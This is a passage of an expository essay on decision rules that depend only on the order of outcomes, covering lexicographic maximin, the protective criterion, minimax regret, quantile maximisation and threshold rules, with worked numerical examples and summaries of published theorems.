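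To single out the lexicographic rules, Maskin keeps the single ranking, the irrelevance of labels and ordinality. He drops the condition on splitting and the condition on limits, which forces ties that we want to break. He instead requires that an act rank above another if it is never worse and sometimes better, and that the choice stay the same when we add states in which the acts have equally good outcomes. If there are infinitely many levels of outcome, only the two lexicographic rules meet these conditions, and weak pessimism again excludes the optimistic one.

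When the list of possible outcomes is short, other rules can also meet the conditions. Maskin constructs an agent with only three levels of outcome, say Bad, Fair and Excellent. It follows lexicographic maximin except that it prefers one Bad and two Excellents to three Fairs. This agent satisfies weak pessimism and every condition for the lexicographic rules. With three levels, no other outcomes can form the same pattern, so ordinality doesn't require the agent to make the same choice anywhere else. The exception disappears if we also require that splitting a state make no difference when the acts have no outcome in common. The agent violates this condition because, when the two Excellent states are merged, it prefers two Fairs to one Bad and one Excellent. With this extra condition, the theorem holds for lists of any length.

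### States as persons

Maskin proves the theorem for infinitely many levels by translating it into a problem about societies, which the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers had already solved. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) is about a planner who ranks policies by how well off each person would be. If we read "person" for "state", S leaves three people at level 4, while G leaves them at levels 0, 5 and 9. The conditions translate as follows.

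| Choice under ignorance | Choice for a society |
|---|---|
| An act that is never worse and sometimes better ranks higher | A policy that is worse for nobody and better for somebody ranks higher |
| Labels of states do not matter | Names of persons do not matter |
| States in which the acts agree do not matter | Persons whom the choice does not affect do not matter |
| Only the order of outcomes counts | Only the order of well-being levels counts, within and between persons |
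| Weak pessimism | The planner does not always favour the better off |

In a society, the nested ranges become a conflict between two people who prefer different policies, one of whom is worse off than the other under both. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that the planner must either always side with the worse-off person in such conflicts or always side with the better-off person. From this they derive lexicographic maximin, which the economist Amartya Sen had defined in connection with the philosopher John Rawls's work, and its optimistic counterpart.

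Their paper also shows that if the planner can compare gains between persons but not levels, requirements like those in the table lead to utilitarianism, which ranks policies by the sum of utilities. Such a planner might know that Ann gains twice as much as Bob but not which of them is better off. The argument adapts Milnor's derivation of the principle of insufficient reason. If the planner can compare neither levels nor gains, d'Aspremont and Gevers take Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to mean that only a dictatorship is possible, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail. This dictatorship corresponds to an agent that cares about only one state.

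Lexicographic maximin gives similar power to whoever is worst off, instead of to a particular person. If the worst-off person prefers S and a million better-off people prefer G, the planner chooses S. D'Aspremont and Gevers call this extremism, and they doubt that a planner would ever be in a situation that requires it. In their view, anyone who can compare people at all should be able to compare both levels and gains, so they suspect that comparing only levels doesn't really reduce the information a planner needs.

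This doubt is weaker for a single agent that learns about outcomes from errorless comparisons. More comparisons would never reveal the distances between outcomes, so the agent isn't leaving them out to save effort. The analogy between states and people is also imperfect, because a state, unlike a person, can be split in two by describing it in more detail.

### Three rules that survive splitting

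Lexicographic maximin depends on how we divide the states. It prefers (0, 9) to (5, 0), because both acts have a worst outcome of 0 and 9 is better than 5. If we split the first state in two, the acts become (0, 0, 9) and (5, 5, 0). Their second-worst outcomes are now 0 and 5, so the preference reverses.

The *protective criterion*, a variant introduced by Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson, avoids this. To compare two acts, the agent ignores states where their outcomes are equally good and compares the worst outcomes in the remaining states. G and (0, 0, 9) differ only in the second state, where G yields 5 and the other act yields 0, so the agent prefers G. The acts (0, 9) and (5, 0) differ in both states and have the same worst outcome, so the agent is indifferent between them. Splitting a state doesn't change this.

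| Comparison | Maximin | Lexicographic maximin | Protective criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5, 9) with (0, 0, 9) | tie | (0, 5, 9) | (0, 5, 9) |
| (0, 9) with (5, 0) | tie | (0, 9) | tie |
| The same after splitting: (0, 0, 9) with (5, 5, 0) | tie | (5, 5, 0) | tie |

Gustafsson's theorem implies that no rule can have every advantage here. The protective criterion, like Jaffray and Cohen's criteria, lacks transitive indifference.

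Congar and Maniquet, in *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, prove that only three criteria meet all five of their requirements. Strict preferences must be transitive, though indifference need not be. The agent must satisfy Savage's independence condition, so if two acts agree in some states, what they yield there must not affect the choice between them. Duplicating a state must not matter, a strong version of dominance must hold, and the choice must not depend on certain changes of scale. They call the three criteria *protective*, *hazardous* and *neutral*. The hazardous criterion is the optimistic counterpart of the protective one and compares the best outcomes in the states where the acts differ. The neutral criterion yields a strict preference only when the other two agree on it. *Complete ignorance and independence axiom* (1986) had earlier studied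 whether Savage's condition is compatible with axioms for complete ignorance.

Congar and Maniquet's scale invariance appears to cover only linear changes, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It is a weaker requirement than ordinal invariance, because a rule that gives the same ranking after every increasing change of scale also does so after these linear ones. So any ordinal-invariant rule that meets the other four requirements must be one of the three criteria. All three are ordinal-invariant, because they depend only on which outcomes are equal and which of two outcomes is better. Congar and Maniquet therefore derive ordinal invariance rather than assuming it as Maskin does, which makes their theorem more informative.

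The protective criterion ranks S above G, the hazardous criterion ranks G above S, and the neutral criterion ranks neither above the other. An agent using the neutral criterion will never prefer an act that another criterion in the group ranks lower, but it will often need some other way to decide between acts.

### Giving up a large gain for a small one

A common objection to maximin is that it favors a trivial improvement in the worst case over much larger gains elsewhere. Suppose one act yields 4 in every state, while another yields 3.99 in one state and 9 in the others. An agent that uses maximin chooses the first act, giving up a possible gain of 5 to avoid a possible loss of 0.01. Lexicographic maximin and the protective criterion lead to the same choice.

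A defender can reply that the agent doesn't know the loss is trivial, because it knows only that 4 is better than 3.99. Replacing 3.99 with 0 preserves the order, so the new scale is equally good, but on it the loss is 4, nearly as large as the possible gain of 5. An agent that knows only the order can't distinguish the original choice from one between a steady 4 and an option that yields 0 or 9.

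This reply answers the example, but it does not show that maximin is right. The same reply can defend maximax against the complaint that it risks a disaster for a tiny gain, as when an agent gives up a steady 4 for an act that yields 0 or 4.01. "Disaster" and "tiny" also describe distances between rewards. If we dismiss both complaints, we have no reason left to prefer one rule to the other. Weak pessimism provides a reason to prefer maximin. It assumes only that the agent is sometimes cautious, but ordinality then implies that an agent that is cautious in one choice is cautious in all of them.

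A scale that would justify maximin shows how extreme the rule is. Suppose the agent weighs possible gains and losses equally, and Bad, Fair, Good and Excellent are worth 0, 4, 6 and 7. Each step up is then worth more than all the higher steps together. The agent could therefore always lose more than it could gain by switching from a steady act to one whose range extends further in both directions, so it chooses as maximin does. If the grades are instead worth 0, 1, 3 and 7, each step is worth more than all the lower ones together, and the agent chooses as maximax does. Both scales fit the order of the grades, as do many less extreme ones.

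The reply also depends on the agent having no other information. Suppose one treatment will certainly leave a patient with a limp, and another will leave her with either a limp and a faint scar or a full recovery. Maximin recommends the certain limp. She would probably find this absurd, because she knows that the scar matters far less to her than the limp. She therefore knows something about distances, even if she cannot put a number on either, which she could not use under ordinality. Most patients know more than a bare order, and she has good reason to reject ordinality for this choice.

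### Counting places in the order

As a compromise between maximin and maximax, an agent might number the outcomes from worst to best and choose the option whose numbers have the highest total. In the table for S and G, the outcomes 0, 4, 5 and 9 take places 1 to 4. S has a total of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 and G has 1 + 3 + 4 = 8, so the agent takes G. No increasing change of scale affects these places, so the rule gives the same ranking on every admissible scale.

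The theorems do not cover this rule because an act's total depends on the other acts in the table. Suppose the agent gets a further option that yields 1, 2 and 3 in the three states. This option should be irrelevant because it is worse than S in every state, but it adds three outcomes between 0 and 4, which moves 4, 5 and 9 to places 5, 6 and 7. S now totals 15 and G totals 1 + 6 + 7 = 14, so the agent switches to S. Maskin's condition that choices come from a single ranking rules out this switch.

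The agent could instead use each outcome's place in a permanent list, such as the five grades. Then adding an option does not change the totals. However, this treats the steps between neighbouring grades as equal, so dividing Good into two grades can change the agent's choices. The principle of insufficient reason similarly treats states as equally likely, so dividing a state in two can change the agent's choices.

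### Why regret needs distances

Savage's *minimax regret* is another rule that uses no probabilities. The regret of an act in a state is the best reward available in that state minus the act's reward there. The agent chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest.

For S and G, the best available rewards in the three states are 4, 5 and 9. S has regrets of 0, 1 and 5, and G has regrets of 4, 0 and 0. The largest regret is 5 for S and 4 for G, so the agent takes G. If every reward is replaced by its square root, the regrets become 0, 0.24 and 1 for S, and 2, 0 and 0 for G. The largest regret is now 1 for S and 2 for G, so the agent takes S. Minimax regret is therefore not ordinal-invariant, because taking square roots changes the choice but keeps the rewards in the same order.

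The order of outcomes determines some comparisons between regrets. On every scale, getting 4 instead of 9 is a larger regret than getting 4 instead of 5, because the gap from 4 to 9 includes the gap from 4 to 5. But S's largest regret is the gap from 4 to 9, and G's is the gap from 0 to 4. Neither gap includes the other, so which is larger depends on the scale.

Unlike maximin, the regret rule compares differences in reward across states, not levels. Adding 10 to the rewards of both acts in the second state raises the levels there but leaves every regret unchanged. Similarly, a utilitarian planner can compare people's gains without knowing who is better off. An agent that knows only the order of its rewards can compare levels but not differences.

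Even on an interval scale, where regrets are meaningful, minimax regret would violate Maskin's requirement of a single ranking. On the original scale, suppose the agent can also choose an act that yields 9, 0 and 0. The best available reward in the first state rises from 4 to 9, so the regrets become 5, 1 and 5 for S, 9, 0 and 0 for G, and 0, 5 and 9 for the new act. S now has the smallest maximum regret, so adding the new act makes the agent switch from G to S, even though it does not choose the new act.

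### Is ignorance ever complete?

The case against the median depends on the condition about splitting states, which is reasonable only if the agent has no probabilities. In *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that any agent is in this position. He finds it puzzling that someone could be unable to give the states even vague or indeterminate probabilities. He suspects that the idea comes from a time when theorists recognised only objective probabilities, which an agent might not know.

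If he is right, splitting a state should not produce new states that count as much as the old ones. Suppose the three states in the example of S and G are equally likely. If we split the first into three equally likely parts, each has a probability of one ninth. G still yields 0, 5 and 9 with a probability of one third each, so its median reward is still 5, and an agent that ranks acts by their medians still takes G.

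## Which rules ignore the scale when probabilities are known?

When the states have probabilities, splitting a state does not change an act's median or any other percentile. An agent that knows the probabilities can therefore use many rules between maximin and maximax, such as comparing acts by their 10th or 90th percentile, without knowing anything about the distances between rewards.

### Ranking acts by a quantile

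Choose a level τ between 0 and 1. The *τ-quantile* of an act is the lowest reward z for which

P(the act yields z or less) ≥ τ.

The median is the quantile at τ = 1/2. A *quantile rule* ranks acts by their τ-quantiles, with the same τ for every act.

The steady act S yields 4 for certain, so all its quantiles are 4. If the three states are equally likely, the gamble G has a 1/3 chance of yielding 0 or less and a 2/3 chance of yielding 5 or less, and it is certain to yield 9 or less.

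| Level τ | Quantile of S | Quantile of G | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/3 | 4 | 0 | S |
| Above 1/3, up to 2/3 | 4 | 5 | G |
| Above 2/3 | 4 | 9 | G |

Taking square roots changes the quantiles of G to 0, 2.24 and 3 and those of S to 2, so the last column stays the same. It stays the same under any strictly increasing φ. An act's reward is z or less in exactly the states where its rescaled reward is φ(z) or less, so the two events have the same probability. The quantile of the rescaled act is therefore φ applied to the original quantile, and φ keeps the quantiles of any two acts in the same order.

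Rostek treats maximin as the case τ = 0 and maximax as the case τ = 1, the two ends of the range, ignoring outcomes with zero probability.

Quantiles can also describe first-order stochastic dominance. Manski and Tetenov cite a theorem by Levy and Kroll that one act dominates another if and only if its quantile is at least as high at every level and higher at some level. So if every τ ranks two acts the same way, apart from ties at some levels, then expected utility ranks them the same way on every admissible scale, and vice versa. Choosing a τ settles the cases that dominance leaves open, such as S and G.

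### Attitudes to risk

The economist Charles Manski introduced the quantile rule to decision theory. In *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1986), he looked for models of rational choice whose predictions stay the same under every increasing transformation of utility. He found two and worked out their consequences, but did not derive either from axioms about preferences.

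In expected utility theory, an agent's attitude to risk depends on the curvature of its utility function, which the order of its rewards does not determine. In the quantile model, it depends on τ. Manski calls one act riskier than another if there is a separating reward level such that the riskier act is at least as likely as the other to end at or below each lower level, and at least as likely to end above each higher level. G is riskier than S, with 4 as the separating level. The acts need not have equal means, or any means at all. Manski proves that if an agent likes the riskier act at least as much as the other, so does any agent with a higher τ.

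This comparison holds for large and small gambles, and even between agents that rank the outcomes differently. Expected utility does not allow such a simple comparison, because one agent's utility function may curve more sharply than another's over small sums and less sharply over large ones.

Manski applies the model to a search problem. Suppose someone must decide in advance how many job offers to obtain. Each offer is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 and costs 0.05 to obtain, and she will accept the best. All n offers are worth z or less with probability zⁿ, so the τ-quantile of the best offer is the z at which zⁿ = τ. After costs, the quantile is

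τ^(1/n) − 0.05n.

With τ = 0.5 this is highest at three offers. A more cautious searcher with τ = 0.2 obtains five, and a bolder one with τ = 0.8 obtains two. The searcher needs to know the net amount she will end up with, but not how her satisfaction grows with it, which an expected-utility maximiser would also need to know.

### The chance of passing a threshold

In Manski's other model, the agent chooses the act with the highest chance of doing better than a fixed threshold outcome. If the threshold is Bad, S is certain to do better and G has a 2/3 chance, so the agent takes S. If it is Fair, S has no chance and G still has a 2/3 chance, so the agent takes G. Higher thresholds lead to more risk-taking, as do higher values of τ in the quantile rule, which fixes a probability and compares the outcomes at that quantile.

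The threshold has to be an outcome rather than a number. If an agent sets its threshold at 4 and then takes square roots of the rewards, it must change the threshold to 2. Otherwise neither S nor G can pass it, and the preference for G becomes a tie.

Manski traces this rule to the mathematician Harald Cramér in 1930. He also reports Kenneth Arrow's observation that it maximises expected utility for an agent whose utility is 1 above the threshold and 0 otherwise. This is consistent with the earlier finding that expected utility depends on the scale, because Arrow's function is not an admissible scale. It gives Good and Excellent the same number when the threshold is Fair. The agent avoids depending on distances by discarding most of its own ranking, so it is indifferent between a certain Good and a certain Excellent. A quantile rule is never indifferent between certain outcomes of different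 rank, because every quantile of a certain outcome is that outcome.

### Why the order of rewards leads to quantiles

Manski's models could have been two examples among many. Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, shows why quantiles have a special place. He considers functions that give each probability distribution of rewards a single value, and imposes three conditions:

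- *Ordinal covariance*: this is the order invariance of the first section, applied to distributions and to continuous, strictly increasing changes of scale.
- *Monotonicity*: a distribution that stochastically dominates another does not have a lower value.
- *Semicontinuity*: the value may jump in only one direction as distributions converge to a limit.

The quantile functions are the only ones that meet all three.

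Under ordinal covariance, a single valuation fixes τ for every reward that is spread continuously over an interval. Suppose the agent values a reward that is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 at 0.3. It must then value the square of this reward at 0.09. The square is 0.09 or less exactly when the original reward is 0.3 or less, so 0.09 is the 0.3-quantile of the square. We can obtain any other continuously spread reward in the same way, by applying an increasing function to the original one, so the agent must value that reward at its 0.3-quantile too. Distributions like G's, in which single outcomes have positive probability, need further argument. For example, either number can be taken as the median of an even chance of 0 and 9. Semicontinuity makes the agent either choose the lower number in all such cases or choose the higher number in all of them.

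Knowing a little about the scale may not widen the choice of rules. *Quantiles and Medians* reports that all its theorems still hold when functions have to respect only the increasing transformations that are also concave, which include the square root but not the square.

### Probabilities from choices, without distances

Chambers takes the probabilities as given, whereas Rostek, like Savage, starts from preferences among acts and derives both the probabilities and the quantile rule. Her central axiom requires each act to have a *pivotal event*, a set of states in which the act yields a single outcome that determines how the agent ranks it. For an agent that uses the median, the pivotal event of G is state 2, where G yields 5. Changing the 9 to any number that is at least 5, or the 0 to any number that is at most 5, does not change how the agent ranks G.

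Her other four axioms are less unusual. The preferences must form a single ranking, and the agent must not be indifferent among all acts. Choices that show one event to be more likely than another must not reverse when outcomes elsewhere change. The states must also be divisible into events small enough that adding one of them to either side of certain comparisons does not overturn a strict preference.

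If numbers can represent an agent's ranking of outcomes, the agent satisfies the five axioms if and only if it maximises the τ-quantile of utility for some τ from 0 to 1. The value of τ is unique, the utilities are unique only up to increasing transformations, and the probabilities are unique when τ is strictly between 0 and 1. When τ is 0 or 1, the agent's choices show little more than which events it considers possible.

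Savage finds out which of two events an agent thinks more likely by seeing which she would rather bet on. This can fail for a median maximiser. Suppose she thinks event E has a probability of 0.3 and event F a probability of 0.2, and must choose which of them will make her lose a prize. She keeps the prize with a probability of more than one half either way, so the medians are equal and she is indifferent. Rostek solves this by adding a third event, with probability 0.25, to both. The agent now loses the prize with probability 0.55 if she chooses E and 0.45 if she chooses F. The medians differ, and her preference for F reveals that she thinks E more likely.

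The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms derive distances between rewards from preferences among lotteries, but Rostek's theorem shows that an agent can have definite probabilities without definite distances. One can infer from the agent's choices exactly how likely it thinks each event is, but nothing about distances, because it would make the same choices on every admissible scale.

The axiom about likelihood comparisons is needed only to make the probabilities additive. Without it, the agent maximises a quantile computed from weights that never fall when an event gains states but need not be additive. *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing* (2024) derives such quantiles from ordinality when the agent may lack a single probability distribution. Marichal's values in the previous section, which take the highest of several minimums, are the case where every event has weight 0 or 1.

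### One axiom, and what it assumes

A slightly stronger form of ordinality can replace all of Chambers's conditions. In *One axiom to rule them all*, Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022) consider values that depend only on the probability distribution of an act's rewards. They require that applying any continuous increasing function to the rewards changes the value by the same function, even if the function is flat in places. Only quantiles meet this requirement, so dominance follows without being assumed.

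The axiom requires more than agreement on all admissible scales because it also covers functions with flat stretches. A function that is flat between Good and Excellent merges the two grades, and an agent that knows Excellent is better than Good has no reason to accept the merged scale.

The mode, an act's most probable outcome, shows why the stronger axiom matters. Suppose act A yields Bad with probability 0.4, and Good and Excellent with probability 0.3 each. Its mode is Bad, however we renumber the grades. If we merge Good and Excellent, the merged grade has probability 0.6 and becomes the mode, which violates the stronger axiom. Ranking acts by their mode also violates dominance. If act B yields Bad with probability 0.4 and Good with probability 0.6, its mode is Good, so it ranks above A even though A dominates it. An agent that wants only agreement on admissible scales must therefore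 assume dominance separately, as Chambers does. This is a small extra assumption, because a dominating act already has the higher expected value on every admissible scale.

The axiom cannot be extended to functions with jumps. Suppose a rule assigns the value v to a reward spread continuously over an interval. One function turns rewards of v or more into 1 and lower rewards into 0. Another turns only rewards above v into 1 and the rest into 0. The reward equals v with probability zero, so both functions produce the same distribution, and the rule must assign it a single value. But the extended axiom would require that value to be 1 for the first function and 0 for the second.

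Fadina and colleagues also prove a version for choices rather than values. It requires only that transforming two acts in the same way never reverse a weak preference between them, and that each act be exactly as good as some certain reward. The agent must then maximise a quantile, minimise one, or be indifferent among all acts. If it prefers a higher certain reward to a lower one, it must maximise a quantile. The theorem does not cover the threshold rule, because a certain reward either passes the threshold or fails, so none is exactly as good as an act with a one-half chance of passing.

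### Counting the states in which one act does better

An agent can also compare acts two at a time and prefer the one that is more likely to give the better outcome. Under this *pairwise majority* rule, G beats S when the three states are equally likely, because G does better in two of them. Han's vote in the second section instead matched the worst reward of one act with the worst of the other, regardless of the states in which they occurred.

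Pairwise majority uses even less information than a quantile rule, since the agent only has to say which outcome is better within each state. Its result therefore stays the same even if every state has its own scale. As the first section explained, almost no summary values have this property. Pairwise majority has it because it doesn't use a summary value, but without one its comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose the following states are equally likely.

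| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 9 |

A beats B in states 1 and 3, B beats C in states 1 and 2, and C beats A in states 2 and 3. Whichever act the agent considers, it prefers another. Requiring a larger majority does not solve the problem. If we extend the pattern to eleven acts and eleven equally likely states, the preferences still form a circle, with each act losing to another in ten of the eleven states.

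The three acts have identical chances of yielding 4, 5 and 9, so expected utility and every quantile rule rank them equally. If we raise each reward of B by 0.5, B stochastically dominates A, but A still does better in states 1 and 3, so pairwise majority ranks A above B. It thus violates the one requirement that holds under every admissible scale. This is not always a fault, because someone who will later regret having chosen the worse act may care how often that happens, which can't be determined from the separate distributions of A and B. She would still need a way to choose among all three acts.

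Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied this rule as part of *qualitative decision theory*, which tries to avoid using numbers for either values or likelihoods. The computer scientists Didier Dubois, Hélène Fargier and Patrice Perny require that the choice between two acts depend only on which act has the better outcome in each state. The agent must then compare how likely the first act is to do better with how likely the second is. They find that if strict preferences must also be transitive, likelihood can no longer behave like ordinary probability. An event that is more likely than each of two separate alternatives must also be more likely than the two combined.

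Some probabilities do have this property, such as 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, where each state is more likely than all the less likely ones combined. A majority comparison then depends only on the most likely state in which the two acts differ, so no circle can arise. But the agent then prefers (5, 0, 0) to (4, 9, 9) because of a slightly better outcome in the first state. With equally likely states, the requirement instead avoids circles by preventing the agent from treating two states as more likely than one. This leaves many choices open, including the one between S and G.

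Rostek distinguishes quantile maximisation from this approach because quantile maximisation uses probabilities in the ordinary sense. Unlike pairwise majority, it also requires a single ranking of outcomes across states, which gives it a summary value and so makes its preferences transitive.

### What a quantile ignores

An agent that uses the median is indifferent between G, which yields 0, 5 and 9, and an act that yields 4, 5 and 9. It considers how likely an outcome is to be at least as good as the median, but not how good or bad the other outcomes are. Bellini and Peri (2021), in *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles*, call this property *locality*. Moving probability only among outcomes above the quantile, or only among those below it, doesn't change the value. They show that locality also allows a wider family of rules, in which τ can fall as the reward rises.

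Bellini and Peri note that ordinal covariance is the stronger condition and implies locality. G illustrates part of the reason. An increasing function can leave 0 and 5 unchanged and turn 9 into 900. If a rule values G at 5, ordinal covariance requires the value to stay at 5 after this change, so the value cannot depend on how good the best outcome is.

The resulting choices can be hard to accept, even for an agent that knows only the order. Suppose act A has a 49 per cent chance of Bad and a 51 per cent chance of Fair, while act B has a 51 per cent chance of Weak and a 49 per cent chance of Excellent. The median is Fair for A and Weak for B, so the agent takes A, although B never yields Bad and nearly half the time yields Excellent.

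The formula for expected utility as a sum of steps shows which scales would support this choice. A is two percentage points more likely than B to reach Fair or better, but B is 49 points more likely to reach each of the other levels above Bad. A therefore has the higher expected utility only if the step from Weak to Fair is more than 24 times as large as the other three steps together. The order of the grades permits such a scale, so we can't show that the agent has made a mistake. But the scale has to be so extreme that τ = 1/2 looks less like a moderate compromise.

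In Rostek's model of insurance, if everyone can buy full insurance at a fair price, all risk-averse expected-utility maximisers buy it. Among quantile maximisers, only those with τ = 0 insure fully. Some buy no insurance, and the others insure what they regard as the typical loss and accept the risk of an unusual one. Rostek advises against quantile maximisation where the spread of outcomes matters.

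Manski regards the many ties as a weakness and suggests breaking them with further quantiles. The agent might compare medians first, then the quantiles at 1/4, then those at 3/4. When G is compared with the act that yields 4, 5 and 9, the medians tie, and the second step favours the other act because its 1/4 quantile is 4 and G's is 0. If the sequence includes enough quantile levels to distinguish all distributions, the agent always strictly prefers an act that dominates another. The refined rule is still ordinal-invariant, because each step is. However, later quantiles matter only when the earlier ones tie exactly, so the refined rule still chooses A over B.

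Ignoring extreme outcomes is also the rule's main practical attraction. An estimated mean can depend heavily on a few rare outcomes for which there is little evidence. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) points out that expected utility may be undefined when utilities are unbounded and extreme ones are too probable, while quantiles always exist.

Rostek also argues that the median discourages exaggeration. In her example, a planner asks ten citizens how dense a highway network they would like, on a scale from 0 to 1, and their true preferences are independent and uniformly distributed. If the planner builds the average of the answers, everyone who wants more than 0.55 does best to answer 1, and everyone who wants less than 0.45 does best to answer 0. If the planner builds the median, nobody gains by exaggerating, because moving an answer further from the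 median on the same side doesn't change the median. In Rostek's simulations, the median gave higher expected welfare for every population size, even though her planner wants to maximise the sum of utilities. This is a good reason to use the median when the people reporting the numbers have an interest in the result, but a weaker one for an agent to ignore extreme outcomes that it has assessed itself and believes to be real.

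### Sudden changes of value

Suppose the first state in the example has probability p, and the other two states are equally likely. A median maximiser values G as highly as Good while p is below one half, and only as highly as Bad once p reaches one half. Raising p from 1 to 49 per cent therefore makes no difference, but raising it from 49 to 50 does. An expected-utility maximiser may also switch from G to S at some value of p, but only where the two acts are about equally good. A tiny error in a probability can make a quantile maximiser switch even though it ranks the two acts far apart both before and after the switch. Small errors elsewhere are harmless, so the danger depends on how close the estimated probabilities are to τ.

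No other rule that depends on order alone can avoid such jumps. Suppose an agent faces two choices, one between a certain Fair and a gamble that yields Bad with probability q and Excellent otherwise, and the other between a certain Good and the same gamble. In both, the certain outcome ranks between the gamble's two outcomes, so, as with the nested ranges in the previous section, the agent must reach the same verdict in both and cannot be indifferent for any q. This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, which requires that some q make the gamble exactly as good as the certain outcome.

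### The independence axiom

Quantile rules also break the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two options with the same third lottery not change which one the agent prefers. A median maximiser prefers G to S. Now suppose there is a 1/3 chance that the result is Bad whichever act the agent chooses, and a 2/3 chance that the chosen act goes ahead as before. G then ends in Bad with probability 1/3 + 2/9, or 5/9, so its median is Bad. S ends in Bad with probability 1/3, so its median is Fair. The agent therefore switches to S, even though the added risk is the same for both acts.

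A defender of expected utility will see this as irrational, since the added risk gives no reason to favour either act. Manski counts any consistent ranking of probability distributions as rational, and on that view independence is an extra assumption that some agents satisfy. The disagreement matters more when an agent decides in several steps and learns along the way whether the shared risk has occurred.

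Unlike the jumps, this violation is avoidable. Manski proposes breaking ties in the threshold rule with a sequence of further thresholds, and for a finite list of grades the sequence can start at the lowest grade. The agent first compares the acts' chances of avoiding Bad. If these are equal, it compares their chances of doing better than Weak, and so on up the list. Mixing both acts with the same third lottery shrinks all the differences between their chances in the same proportion, so the first nonzero difference keeps its sign and the agent's preference doesn't change. The rule depends only on the order of the grades, ranks all acts, and always prefers an act to any act it dominates.

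Its weakness is extreme caution. The agent chooses a certain Weak over an almost certain Excellent if the Excellent option carries a one-in-a-billion risk of Bad. A quantile maximiser with any ordinary τ would accept that risk. Expected utility can satisfy independence and still weigh the risk against the gain, but it needs the distances between rewards to do so.

### Choosing τ

The order of outcomes does not determine τ. Manski sees no compelling theoretical reason to treat the median as the neutral point between caution and boldness. Han calls the choice of the median arbitrary and asks what would justify any other number, such as 0.618.

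Fadina and colleagues argue for the median by considering distributions without gaps and requiring that any increasing or decreasing function applied to the rewards change the value in the same way. Reversing the scale turns the 0.3-quantile into the 0.7-quantile, so only the median meets the requirement. This requirement suits a statistician who wants to summarise data without favouring high or low values. But an agent choosing between acts prefers higher rewards, and may have good reason to worry more about bad outcomes than to hope for good ones.

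We could instead regard τ as part of the agent's preferences. Expected utility theory also leaves attitudes to risk to the agent, but it needs a whole function to describe them, while the quantile rule needs only one number. We can find τ by offering the agent a choice between a guaranteed Fair and a gamble between Bad and Excellent. The agent takes the gamble exactly when the probability of Bad is below τ.

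The same test shows that an agent should not use the rule if the risk it would accept depends on what it would otherwise get. A quantile maximiser accepts the same risk of Bad whether its certain alternative is Weak, Fair or Good. The patient in the previous section minds a limp far more than a faint scar. She might accept a 10 per cent risk of losing her leg for a chance to be rid of the limp but refuse the same risk for a chance to be rid of the scar, and no value of τ fits both choices.

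An agent that cannot settle on one τ might average several quantiles, but an average depends on the scale. With equally likely states, the quantiles of G at 1/4 and 3/4 are its worst and best rewards, so their average is its Hurwicz score with equal weights, and taking square roots of the rewards reverses the choice between S and G, as before. Groups whose members have different values of τ face a related difficulty. *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026) notes that combining their preferences by quantiles can make one member a dictator, because each preference depends on only one point of the distribution.

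## What if the agent treats the scale itself as uncertain?

Maximin and the quantile rules do not use expected utility. An agent could instead keep expected utility and treat the distances between outcomes as facts it has not yet learned. This approach suits someone who decides for another person. For example, a doctor may know how a patient ranks four grades of recovery and assume that the patient has a definite attitude to risk that nobody has asked about. Each scale consistent with the ranking is then a hypothesis about the patient, and the doctor needs a way to decide when the hypotheses imply different choices.

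The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so we can assign 0 to Bad and 1 to Excellent on every scale. If f and g are the positions of Fair and Good, the order implies only that 0 < f < g < 1. If the three states are equally likely, the steady act S has an expected utility of f and the gamble G has an expected utility of (0 + g + 1)/3. The formulas below and their results for S and G are original unless credited to a named author.

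### How far expected utility can vary

An act's expected utility is a sum in which each step up the scale counts in proportion to the chance of getting at least that far. Since the steps now add up to 1, expected utility is a weighted average of those chances. The chance of reaching a level can only fall as the level rises, so the average lies between the chance of reaching the top and the chance of getting off the bottom:

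P(best outcome) ≤ expected utility ≤ P(anything better than the worst outcome).

No tighter limits are possible. If nearly all the distance from Bad to Excellent lies between Good and Excellent, only Excellent is worth much, and expected utility is close to the chance of Excellent. If nearly all of it lies between Bad and Fair, every grade above Bad is almost as good as Excellent, and expected utility is close to the chance of avoiding Bad.

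S never yields Excellent and always avoids Bad, so its limits are 0 and 1. G has a 1/3 chance of Excellent and a 2/3 chance of avoiding Bad, so its limits are 1/3 and 2/3.

### The Hurwicz rule applied to the limits

An agent can take a weighted average of the two limits:

α × P(best outcome) + (1 − α) × P(anything better than the worst outcome).

The Hurwicz rule over states averages two rewards, so it depends on the scale. This version is ordinal-invariant because it averages two probabilities that stay the same under every increasing change of scale. S scores 1 − α and G scores (2 − α)/3, so G scores higher when α exceeds 1/2.

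Since α is the weight on the worst case, a pessimist chooses the gamble, G. The scale least favourable to S places Fair barely above Bad, so S is worth little more than Bad, while G keeps the full value of its 1/3 chance of Excellent. An optimist assumes that Fair is nearly as good as Excellent, and so chooses S rather than risk Bad. Unlike the pessimist about scales, an agent who uses maximin over states also chooses S.

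We can rewrite the score as

P(best outcome) + (1 − α) × P(any outcome between the best and the worst).

This is expected utility on a scale that gives every intermediate outcome the number 1 − α. The agent therefore satisfies the independence axiom and avoids the sudden jumps of the quantile rules. But it ignores part of what it knows, because it is indifferent between getting Fair for certain and getting Good for certain. At α = 1 the rule maximises the chance of Excellent, and at α = 0 it maximises the chance of avoiding Bad. Both are cases of Manski's threshold rule.

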